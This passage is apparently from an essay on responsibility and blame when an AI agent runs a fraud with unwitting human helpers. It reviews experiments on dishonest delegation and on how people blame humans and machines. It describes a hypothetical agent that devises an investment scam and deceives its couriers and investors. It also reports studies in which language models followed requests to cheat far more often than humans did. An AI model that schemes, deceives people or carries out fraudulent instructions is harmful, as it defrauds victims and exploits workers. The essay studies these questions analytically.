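Zellentin (2018), in *Outcome Responsibility*, considers a similar problem about climate change, where people blamelessly harmed others through past emissions. She notes that the usual justification for making them liable appeals to social practices, such as strict liability. There is no established practice of this kind for people who run errands for AI agents.

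Adams (2014), in *No Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, asks how a person should behave given her relation to an outcome, rather than how others should treat her because of it. The distinction is useful for Ana, who may have good reasons to do things that nobody is entitled to demand of her.

| Duty | How strong it is for Ana | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Stop helping | Strong | If she carries on, she helps knowingly, as Chloe does |
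| Disclose what she knows | Strong | It costs her little and may prevent further losses |
| Preserve evidence | Strong | Deleting it would help to conceal the fraud |
| Give back the fee | Moderate, but stronger if the money was the investors' | She shouldn't profit from their losses |
| Apologise | Mostly optional | She did nothing wrong, but an acknowledgement may help |
| Compensate the investors | Optional | She neither chose the fraud nor could have foreseen it |

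The three strong duties don't depend on outcome responsibility alone. Anyone who found out about the fraud would have reasons to report it and not to assist it. Ana's involvement makes her reasons stronger, because she can do things a stranger can't.

For example, she should do more than turn down further errands, because the mailbox will keep receiving the scheme's post until somebody closes it. But closing it immediately might alert the agent or cause investors' letters to go missing, so she should ask the police first.

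She also has the agent's messages, the rental receipt and the name of the account that hired her. Her copies may be among the few records that the developer and the operator can't delete. It may be reasonable for her to speak to a lawyer before handing them over, but not to wait months while more people invest.

If she gives back her fee, she shouldn't return it to the agent, which could spend it on the scheme. A $25 fee divided among the 40 investors is about 63 cents each, so making up their losses isn't the reason to return it. Her duty to return it is strongest if the agent paid her with the investors' money, because she then has a small part of what it took. If the fee came from the operator's original budget, she has a better case for keeping it because she did honest work, just as few people would expect a cleaner to hand back her wages because her employer turned out to be a swindler.

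An apology could be as simple as "I rented that mailbox. I didn't know what it was for, and I'm sorry." This does what Sussman thinks an apology without fault can do. But Ana doesn't have to track down 40 strangers, some of whom might not want to hear from her. If an investor contacts her, honestly telling them what happened may be worth more than the apology.

Compensation is different because the average investor lost $10,000. If Ana sent one of them $500, it would be an act of generosity, and the others would have no right to complain that she hadn't done the same for them.

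### When the wrongdoer can't apologise or pay

If a human swindler had run the scheme, he would be the obvious person to repay the investors and apologise. An AI agent has no money of its own to repay them with. It can write an apology, but if it isn't a moral agent, it can't take responsibility for the fraud by doing so.

This doesn't increase Ana's debt. If a human swindler died penniless, nobody would think his debts passed to a woman who had rented him a mailbox without knowing about the fraud. With an AI agent, investigators have no swindler to question, which may make Ana's information more valuable. That is a reason for her to cooperate fully, not to pay more.

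The operator and the developer are in a different position. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, argues that the people who build and deploy autonomous systems should take responsibility for the harm those systems cause, even if there is a responsibility gap and nobody is to blame. He starts from familiar cases. If a child pours hot gravy over a cousin at a family dinner, we expect the parents to apologise and help clean up, even though they didn't pour it.

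Goetze calls this kind of connection moral entanglement, which arises when it is unclear where a person's own agency ends and the behaviour of someone or something else begins. Developers choose an AI system's training data, decide what to reward and judge when its training is complete, so their choices continue to affect what it does. When the system causes harm, they should apologise, offer compensation where possible, explain what happened and change the system to stop it happening again. Goetze thinks stronger entanglements create obligations, while weaker ones only give people reasons to act.

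That would put far more of the burden on the developer than on Ana. But Goetze measures the strength of an entanglement by how important the connection is to a person's identity. This test is doubtful because it could let off a developer who doesn't care about his job and burden a gig worker who takes pride in hers. It seems better to ask who had the most control over the agent, who stood to profit from it and who can stop it from doing the same thing again.

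By those standards, the operator should at least return any of the investors' money it received from the agent, even if it wasn't careless. The developer should investigate and fix the agent, and is better placed than Ana to insure against such losses. Goetze also thinks developers can take some credit for the good their systems do, which makes it harder for them to disown the harm.

Ana still risks becoming the main target of the investors' anger, because her name is on the rental form. Sussman suggests that the lorry driver let the parents blame him for a while, since arguing with them would be cruel and anger may give them a little relief from grief. This is good advice for the driver, because nobody else escapes scrutiny as a result. But it is bad advice for Ana, because investors who blame her may ask fewer questions about who released the agent and who failed to supervise it.

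She can be sympathetic and still tell them that she was deceived. If the developer or operator encouraged her to apologise in public but said nothing about its own part, it would be taking advantage of her decency, and she should refuse.

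## Do people behave less honestly when they act through machines?

Ana may feel worse about the fraud than she should. Ben and Chloe may feel less guilty than they should, if working with a machine makes a dishonest act feel less like their own. Psychologists and economists have run experiments on this, but most participants gave instructions to a machine, whereas Ben and Chloe take instructions from one.

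### Reporting dice through a machine

The main evidence comes from 13 experiments by Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), reported in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In many of them, a participant watches ten die rolls on a screen and reports the results, earning one cent per point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents, while one who reported all sixes earned 60.

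In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple computer program do it for them. In the second, with 801 people, those offered the program could still choose to report for themselves. About half did, and the table leaves them out. The honesty rates were almost the same in both experiments.

| Who or what reported the rolls | What the participant did | People in each experiment | Honest |
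|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | 152 and 205 | 95% |
| A program with explicit rules | Chose the number it should report for each possible roll | 142 and 104 | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Picked one of three sets of past reports: honest, partly dishonest or always six | 150 and 103 | About 50% |
| A program with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 153 and 99 | About 15% |

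The last figure needs some care because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so about 14 percent of people would have looked honest if everyone had picked a setting at random. But they clearly didn't pick at random. According to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, between a third and a half of the people with the dial cheated as much as they could. The main results also held when the researchers measured how much people over-reported instead of sorting them into honest and dishonest.

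Participants could earn at most 25 cents by cheating, and the money came only from the researchers' budget. Someone who would turn a dial to cheat for that amount might still refuse to help take a stranger's savings.

### Cheating without asking for a lie

Köbis and colleagues attribute the results to the "moral cost" of cheating. Many people would like the extra money but don't want to see themselves as dishonest. Telling the program to report a six whenever the die shows a two requires them to state the lie explicitly. Someone who instead turns the dial towards profit gets a similar false report without asking for one, and can tell herself that she only set a goal.

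This explanation fits the large drop in honesty between explicit rules and the dial. It doesn't explain why honesty fell from 95 to 75 percent when people wrote explicit rules, a drop the researchers hadn't expected. The three ways of instructing the program also differ in more than vagueness, since writing six rules is a different task from turning a dial.

*Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation* (Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues, 2025) tested the explanation more directly by giving all 788 participants the dial. Half could see a table of what the program would report at each setting. Separately, half had a dial that ran from "maximize honesty" to "maximize cheating" instead of from accuracy to profit.

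The table of reports didn't reduce cheating. People who had it tried about seven or eight settings on average, compared with about three without it, but they chose much the same final settings. The new labels lowered the average setting from 4.8 to 3.6 out of 7, though 20 percent of people who saw them still chose the maximum, which was labelled as cheating.

So people seem to mind the word "cheating" more than knowing that they are cheating. Uncertainty about exactly what the machine will do doesn't seem to be what makes them cheat. Alternatively, some people may not have thought of "maximize profit" as cheating, because earning as much as possible is a normal aim in a paid game. Engelmann and colleagues found some support for this, since participants rated a high setting as more morally acceptable when the labels were neutral.

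### Asking a person or a chatbot

These experiments compare using a machine with acting alone, so they can't show whether a machine makes people less honest than a human assistant would. Köbis and colleagues therefore had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both a person and a language model. Participants reported that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating. The researchers found no evidence that participants asked the machine to cheat more often than they asked the person.

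In a tax game with 695 participants, people were slightly less honest when a machine declared their income than when another person did. They earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare it, with 35 percent of the declared amount going to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted the machine to declare 82.9 percent of their income and the person to declare 85.0 percent. The evidence that people cheat more through a machine than on their own is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they cheat more through a machine than through another person.

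The bigger difference was in how often the assistants obeyed. The researchers recruited 975 people to carry out the dice instructions and 869 for the tax instructions, and paid them more if they did what the writer wanted. In the dice game, the human assistants carried out about 40 percent of the requests to cheat fully, while language models carried out about 95 percent. In the tax game, the humans carried out 26 percent and the models 61 percent.

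When Köbis and colleagues passed on requests to declare nothing in the tax game, the people and the machine declared the full income equally often, 35 percent of the time. But the people compromised by declaring part of the income 39 percent of the time, while the machine did so only 4 percent of the time.

These results come from GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which are old by late 2026, so the exact rates probably don't apply to current agents. In the dice game, a general reminder about fairness and integrity made only GPT-4 mostly honest. In the tax game, the same reminder placed at the end of the user's instructions made every model except Llama mostly honest. An explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions worked best in both games. Similarly, in Anthropic's replays with a newer model, a firm note from the operator stopped Claude Opus 4.7 from interacting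 with a real company's website.

### Did people feel less responsible?

The idea that people cheat through machines because they feel less responsible is an inference from what people did. Scientific American introduces the research by saying that delegating a task can make people feel less guilty about what follows. Köbis and colleagues asked participants after the game how guilty they felt about the bonus and how responsible they felt for their choices, but found no clear interpretation of the answers. Engelmann and colleagues also asked about guilt, and the ratings were low whichever version of the dial people had.

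It is worth measuring how guilty people feel, because feeling little guilt could help explain why they agree to do things they would otherwise refuse. But it wouldn't show that they were less to blame, just as Ana's regret doesn't show that she was at fault.

Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019), in *Sharing responsibility with a machine*, studied this with a game where two players decide how to divide money with a third. If both choose the selfish option, they get €12 each and the third player gets €2. Otherwise, all three get €10. In one version, a computer made one of the two choices, choosing selfishly as often as people had in earlier rounds. In another, a single person decided alone.

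In the full results, people who decided alone rated their responsibility for the outcome 14 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people who shared the decision with another person. Replacing that person with a computer made no clear difference to these ratings, to guilt or to how often people chose selfishly. This suggests that sharing a decision with a computer can reduce people's sense of responsibility about as much as sharing it with a person.

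The study had 399 participants, but only about 60 people made decisions in each version, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The difference in guilt, for example, could plausibly have been 10 points in either direction. On one measure, people did feel about 19 points more responsible for the other decider's payment when a computer chose on that person's behalf, perhaps because that person no longer had a say. Strobel and Kirchkamp reported a strong effect on perceived responsibility in a 2017 conference version, but none in the published abstract. They may have emphasised a different comparison, but the discrepancy is a good reason not to rely on a single rating.

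More recent work finds that an AI partner can make people feel *more* responsible. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked 302 people to imagine processing bank loans with either a human colleague or an AI system. In the scenario, the team turned out to have discriminated against some applicants, and it was unclear who was at fault. People rated their own responsibility at 47.8 out of 100 with an AI partner and 40.8 with a human one. Two later experiments found differences of about 10 points.

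Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see an AI as working within limits that others have set, and the human as the one who could have questioned the decision. They tested this explanation by having participants judge somebody else, so we can be less sure that it explains how people judge themselves. All the scenarios were imaginary, and the researchers didn't preregister the studies, meaning they hadn't publicly committed to their analyses in advance.

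Even if the explanation is right, it may not apply to Ben. An agent that invents its own fraud and hires couriers for it seems much less constrained than a lending system that follows a bank's rules, so Ben might feel less responsible than the imaginary loan officer. He also chose to collect the parcels despite his suspicions, whereas the loan officer learned of a mistake afterwards.

### When the machine makes the suggestion

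Studies of advice are closer to the investment scheme, because the dishonest idea comes from the AI. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), Leib, Köbis and colleagues paid 1,817 people up to £3 each to roll a die in private and report the result. Some first read advice that encouraged either honesty or lying, written by another person or by GPT-J, an early language model. Others read no advice.

Advice to lie made people less honest, and advice from the AI had the same effect as advice from a person, even when people were told which had written it. Advice to be honest had no effect. Deer, Krishna and Zhang (2025), in *Replication Report*, reran the analysis on the original data and confirmed the main results, including an increase in dishonesty of about 15 percent. They checked the calculations but did not test new people.

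The similar effects of human and AI advice are less surprising than they sound. Leib and colleagues trained GPT-J on the human advice and put both kinds through the same quality checks, so participants read similar texts. This is a fair way to test whether the *label* matters, but it can't show how persuasive an AI would be if it chose its own arguments. The source of advice may also matter more when another player is affected. *Chatbot or Humanaut?* (2024) found that people cooperated and gave more after human advice than after AI advice. (Observers also shift slightly less responsibility onto an AI adviser than onto a human one, according to *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025).)

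But a person who receives advice still makes the decision and keeps the profit, while Ben and Chloe carry out part of the agent's own project for a fee. *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, 2023) studies the situation closest to theirs. Across four experiments, one of which used real incentives, the 1,701 participants were less willing to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one.

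Lanz and colleagues found that people followed unethical instructions from an AI supervisor less often than from a human one, partly because they saw less of a mind in the AI. This is encouraging, since it suggests that some people who would do wrong for a human boss would refuse to do it for a machine. But people may still follow an AI's unethical instructions quite often.

### What this means for Ben and Chloe

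In most of these experiments, a human sets the aim and a machine helps, which is the reverse of the investment scheme. The dial results therefore apply more directly to operators than to helpers. Someone who sets the dial to maximum profit resembles the user in Krook's example who tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The operator in the investment scheme, by contrast, asked for lawful earnings, which at least ruled out fraud.

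Ben may be like the people with the dial, who could profit without putting a lie into words, because he can profit without learning what is in the parcels. An advertisement for "parcel collection" might attract people who would turn down a job "collecting the proceeds of a fraud". If Engelmann and colleagues' result applies here, the neutral wording might even attract people who have guessed the truth. But this is speculative, because their participants were setting a dial for themselves and Ben is doing a job for someone else.

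For Chloe, the most useful evidence comes from the human assistants in Köbis and colleagues' experiments. Like her, they received someone else's dishonest plan and could earn money by carrying it out. Many did and many others refused, with a bonus of at most 50 cents at stake in the dice game or a dollar in the tax game. They knew that people had written the instructions, so we can't tell from the results what they would have done for an AI.

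The studies that do compare human and AI sources disagree. Lanz and colleagues' results suggest that fewer people would help an AI, while Leib and colleagues' suggest that the source would make little difference. A reluctance to work for a machine would protect nobody if workers couldn't tell they were working for one, as many on RentAHuman couldn't.

A better experiment would keep the human assistants and vary who came up with the plan. Researchers could ask both people and AI agents to raise money in a small investment game, then collect the dishonest plans that each came up with unasked. They could match the plans for quality, as Leib and colleagues did with advice. They would then offer new participants a paid job helping with one of the plans, for example by approving a false statement to investors. Other participants would act as the investors, with a few real dollars at stake, and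 the researchers would repay them afterwards.

The job would come from a person with their own plan, an AI agent passing on a person's plan, or an AI agent with its own plan. Comparing the two AI versions would show whether it matters that the plan, and not just the message, came from a machine. Participants would know which version they were in. The profits would go to the same place in all three, since people might otherwise refuse the AI's offer only because they saw no point in making money for software.

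Half the participants would be in Chloe's position, with an offer that makes clear the statement is false. The other half would be in Ben's, with triple pay, a vague description and a button that reveals the plan for free. The researchers would record who takes the job and who presses the button, then ask how guilty and responsible people feel. If about 40 percent of people in Chloe's position would help a human, the study would need roughly 360 people in each group, or a little over 2,000 in all, to reliably detect a fall to 30 percent.

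The researchers could also show the plan to everyone in Ben's position who took the job without pressing the button, and let them withdraw without losing their pay. Seeing who withdrew would help to distinguish people who avoid the truth because it would stop them from people who would have helped anyway. Courts can rarely make that distinction.

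## Whom do people blame when a human and an AI cause harm together?

However guilty Chloe feels, other people will also judge her, the AI agent, the operator and the developer, and some of those people may be jurors. Psychologists have studied how people assign blame in such cases, mostly by asking them to read a short story about a harm and rate everyone involved.

### Who chose the crime

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports the experiments closest to the investment scheme, five studies with nearly 700 people in Britain and the United States. The studies used stories in which a man called Henry Brown and a widely used AI system both play a part in hacking hundreds of bank accounts, costing the bank and its clients millions. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the loss, how much blame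 it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the result.

The researchers varied who gave the instruction, who did the hacking and who chose hacking as the way to get money. The table gives the average blame ratings. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so the two numbers don't have to add up to 100.

| What happens | Blame for the one who gave the instruction | Blame for the one who hacked |
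|---|---|---|
| Henry tells the AI to hack the bank | Henry: 87 | AI: 47 |
| Henry tells the AI to make money, and it chooses hacking | Henry: 50 | AI: 74 |
| The AI tells Henry to hack the bank | AI: 57 | Henry: 87 |
| The AI tells Henry to make money, and he chooses hacking | AI: 26 | Henry: 94 |

The AI got more blame than Henry only when his goal was innocent and the AI chose a criminal way to achieve it. When the AI told Henry to hack the bank and he did, he got 30 points more blame than the AI. When the AI gave him only the goal and he chose the crime, the gap grew to 68 points.

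People also blamed Henry more than the AI for playing the same part, and this held for all four parts, from giving a vague goal to choosing the crime. But people blamed each of them more for ordering the hack than for only asking for money, Henry by 37 points and the AI by 31. People seem to judge an AI that instigates a crime much as they judge a human instigator, though less harshly.

The third row is closest to Chloe's and Dev's position, because the AI comes up with the crime and a human knowingly goes along with it. Being told to by the AI lowered Henry's blame only from 94 to 87. But Henry carries out the whole hack, whereas Chloe signs some papers for a fraud that the agent runs. Carro and Lagnado didn't test a helper with a small part, so we don't know how much people would blame her.

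The operator is more like Henry in the second row, though Henry asked the AI to "generate money quickly" without telling it to keep to the law. His average rating was 50, but it was 49 in another version where he asked for nothing. In that version, he told the AI about his political ambitions, and it decided by itself to gain influence by getting money. Some participants may choose a middling number for anyone the story connects with the crime. Individual ratings of Henry varied widely in both versions.

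### Who could have refused

Carro and Lagnado explain their results partly with an older theory by the psychologist Mark Alicke, in which blame depends on how much control a person seems to have had. People consider whether someone acted freely, how directly the act led to the harm, and whether the person wanted or expected it. A man ordered to rob a bank can refuse, so if he obeys, he probably wants the money too. An AI given the same order may seem to be doing only what it was built to do.

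That would explain why Henry gets so much blame whether he gives the criminal order or follows it. Participants could reasonably assume this, since human assistants in the delegation experiments refused dishonest requests far more often than language models did. But Carro and Lagnado never asked participants how much control they thought each party had, so the explanation remains a plausible guess.

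Most people apparently don't think two parties are equally guilty just because both were equally necessary to the harm. When Henry ordered the AI to hack the bank, participants thought the loss would have been about as unlikely without him as without the AI, but they gave him 40 points more blame.

A simpler study, *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (Liu and Li, 2026), found a similar shift in perceived responsibility towards the AI as its role grew. Liu and Li gave 300 adults a story about a legal decision that turned out badly. When the AI only organised documents, participants rated the human reviewer's responsibility at 5.6 out of 7 and the AI's at 2.0. When the AI did most of the analysis and the human mainly checked for procedural errors, the ratings were 3.9 and 4.8. The stories also gave the reviewer less authority and fewer chances to step in as the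 AI's role grew, so it's unclear which change affected the ratings. The study's records are also poor, with no explanation of why 18 potential participants dropped out of the sample.

### Adding a developer

In another study, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer, a company that had skipped security tests that could have revealed the danger. Participants gave the developer 82 points of blame. Henry received 36, down from 50 without the developer, and the AI received 68, down from 74. The drop in Henry's blame was barely statistically significant, and the drop in the AI's was not significant. Henry's lower score is surprising because the new story also made him look more careless, by having him go grocery shopping while the AI worked unsupervised.

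The researchers suggest that adding another human party changes how people judge the humans but not the machine. This is less convincing because the story in which Henry got 50 also mentioned his political campaign, which the developer story left out. In the first of the five studies, the story mentioned neither the campaign nor the developer, and Henry got 45. The difference between 45 and 36 could be chance in groups of this size.

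The last study had no developer but described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. Henry's blame rating fell to 28, although the story added no new human. People may just spread blame more thinly when they have more parties to rate.

They didn't do this when Henry had ordered the hack. His blame score was then 88 with the developer in the story and 93 with the AI split in two. So a negligent developer might draw blame away from the operator, who asked for lawful earnings, but would probably do little to reduce the blame on Chloe or Dev, who knew about the fraud.

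### Partners and advisers

The stories about Henry make clear who did what, but in real teams it is often uncertain who made the mistake. Nyilasy and colleagues studied this kind of case in their bank-loan experiments. Besides asking people to imagine themselves in the team, they had 602 people judge a bank employee whose team had either falsified clients' financial details or put the wrong file numbers on loan applications. These participants assigned the employee 11 to 14 points more responsibility when the teammate was an AI than when it was a colleague. The seriousness of the error made no clear difference.

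Participants also saw the employee as the more autonomous member of a team with an AI, which statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. In a further experiment, participants rated the AI as having less of a mind than a human colleague, but those ratings didn't explain why they held the human responsible. The effect seemed to depend on whether the AI was free to decide, rather than on how clever or sensitive it was.

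"More responsible" here means a larger share of the responsibility, because Nyilasy and colleagues used a slider that divided it between the two team members. Any points the AI didn't get went to the human. The result therefore shows that people give an AI a smaller share than they would give a human colleague in its place, but not that they would think worse of the human if they rated that person alone.

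This needn't conflict with the ratings of Henry. People blame the AI when a story says it chose the crime by itself, but when the story doesn't say whether it did, they seem to assume the human had more choice.

Unlike the two sets of experiments above, *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) compares someone who hands a task to an AI with someone who hands the same task to another person, when the task goes wrong. It reports that people may judge the delegator more leniently if the task went to a machine. An operator whose AI set up a fraud might therefore be blamed less than an employer whose human assistant did the same, so the paper warns that decision-makers could use machines as a smoke screen.

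Participants rated Henry and the bank employee at no cost to themselves, but *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* measured how much people would pay to punish someone. One group chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a climate charity. The points were worth real money. Then 633 Americans could each spend up to 20 of their own points to punish someone in that group, and each point spent took three from that person.

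People spent an average of 5.4 points punishing a selfish choice made without advice. They spent 4.3 when the person had followed advice to be selfish, and about 6 when the person had ignored advice to be generous. In both cases, there was no clear difference between advice from an AI and advice from a human.

Bad advice reduced the punishment by about a fifth, whether it came from an AI or a human. The study was large enough that it would probably have detected a one-point difference between the two. However, participants couldn't punish the adviser, so they had less reason to think about where the advice came from. Keeping money from a charity is also legal, and people might respond differently to fraud.

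### What makes people blame a machine

Many of these participants blamed an AI to some extent, whether or not it can deserve blame. *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* (Tok, Powell and Guellaï, 2026) covers 36 studies of when people see machines as moral agents. Human-like behaviour encourages people to see them this way. The machine's appearance, the observer's age and culture, and the setting can also matter, such as a military operation or another high-stakes situation. Overall, people credit machines with partial moral agency.

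That fits the lower ratings the AI received for doing what Henry did. It also fits Zhou (2025), who reviewed 162 studies and found that people attribute less agency and responsibility to artificial agents than to humans. The best-known exception is self-driving cars, which people often blame more for an accident than they would blame a human driver.

But the claim that people blame a machine because they see it as a moral agent can be circular. Researchers have only recently developed a direct measure of this perception, so Tok and colleagues also had to rely on indirect signs of it, including blame. If the evidence for the perception is that people blame the machine, then the perception doesn't explain the blame.

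*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) avoids the circle by looking at whether people see a mind in the AI. People who see one blame the AI more and, according to Carro and Lagnado's summary, also hold the human less accountable. Joo points out that an AI is a convenient target because, unlike a person, it doesn't suffer from being blamed. Chloe's lawyer might help her by describing the agent as a cunning manipulator, though the ratings of Henry suggest it wouldn't help her much.

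Wording could have a similar effect. Earlier research shows that readers are more likely to see a thing as the cause of an event if it is the subject of an active verb, as Petersen and Almor (2025) explain in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*. In the story where the AI got 74 points of blame, it "took the initiative" and "decided, autonomously" to hack the bank. The AI might have got less blame if the story had said that Henry's request led the software to produce a series of illegal transfers. This matters outside the laboratory too, because lawyers and journalists also have to choose how to describe what an AI did.

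The way researchers ask about blame can also change people's answers. *The Double Standard of Ownership* (2025) warns that people who rate two parties side by side may compare them, and might blame each party more if they judged it alone. Most of the studies above invited such a comparison, whereas a court that tried only Chloe would not.

### What the ratings can show

These findings don't settle who is complicit. People blamed Henry less when the story described the AI as two components, although he had done exactly the same thing, and a good theory of complicity shouldn't excuse him for that reason. The studies also mostly asked people how much blame or responsibility they would assign, rather than exactly what it was for.

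Carro and Lagnado say that their results run counter to the idea of a responsibility gap, because participants still held humans responsible even when the AI had chosen the crime. The results show that people can usually find a human to blame. But the philosophers who worry about such gaps are asking whether anyone *deserves* the blame, and people can be willing to blame someone who doesn't deserve it.

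The ratings are better evidence of how the public and juries might react. In the most direct test, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in civil cases involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. They first divided the fault by percentage among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. About 36 percent of participants gave the AI some of the fault. The researchers then told them that an AI isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide it again.

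Part of the AI's share of the blame often passed to the user or the victim rather than to the company that deployed the AI. Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage" and find it in 27 to 73 percent of the cases where someone had blamed the AI, depending on how they calculate it.

When a juror leaves the AI out, the other parties' shares of fault rise partly because the shares must still add up to 100 percent. Suppose a juror gives the AI 40 percent of the fault, the company 30, the user 20 and the victim 10. If the juror removes the AI and keeps everyone else in the same proportions, the victim's share rises to about 17 percent, although the juror thinks no worse of the victim than before. Where compensation is reduced by the victim's share of fault, a victim who lost $10,000 would then recover about $8,300 instead of $9,000.

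The 40 investors might do better than that, because all the harms in this experiment were unintended and jurors may be kinder to victims of deliberate fraud. The participants also decided alone, without the discussion a real jury would have.

Even a small leak of blame could ruin Ana financially. Some American courts apply joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect all the compensation from any defendant who is partly at fault. If jurors who couldn't blame the agent put 1 percent of the fault on Ana, whose name is on the rental form, she might have to pay the entire $400,000. Nguyen and colleagues suggest applying the rule to people who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care, so that victims can still recover their losses when blame leaks. Under that proposal, a careless operator could owe the full amount, but Ana would not owe it on that basis, because she neither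 deployed nor used the agent.
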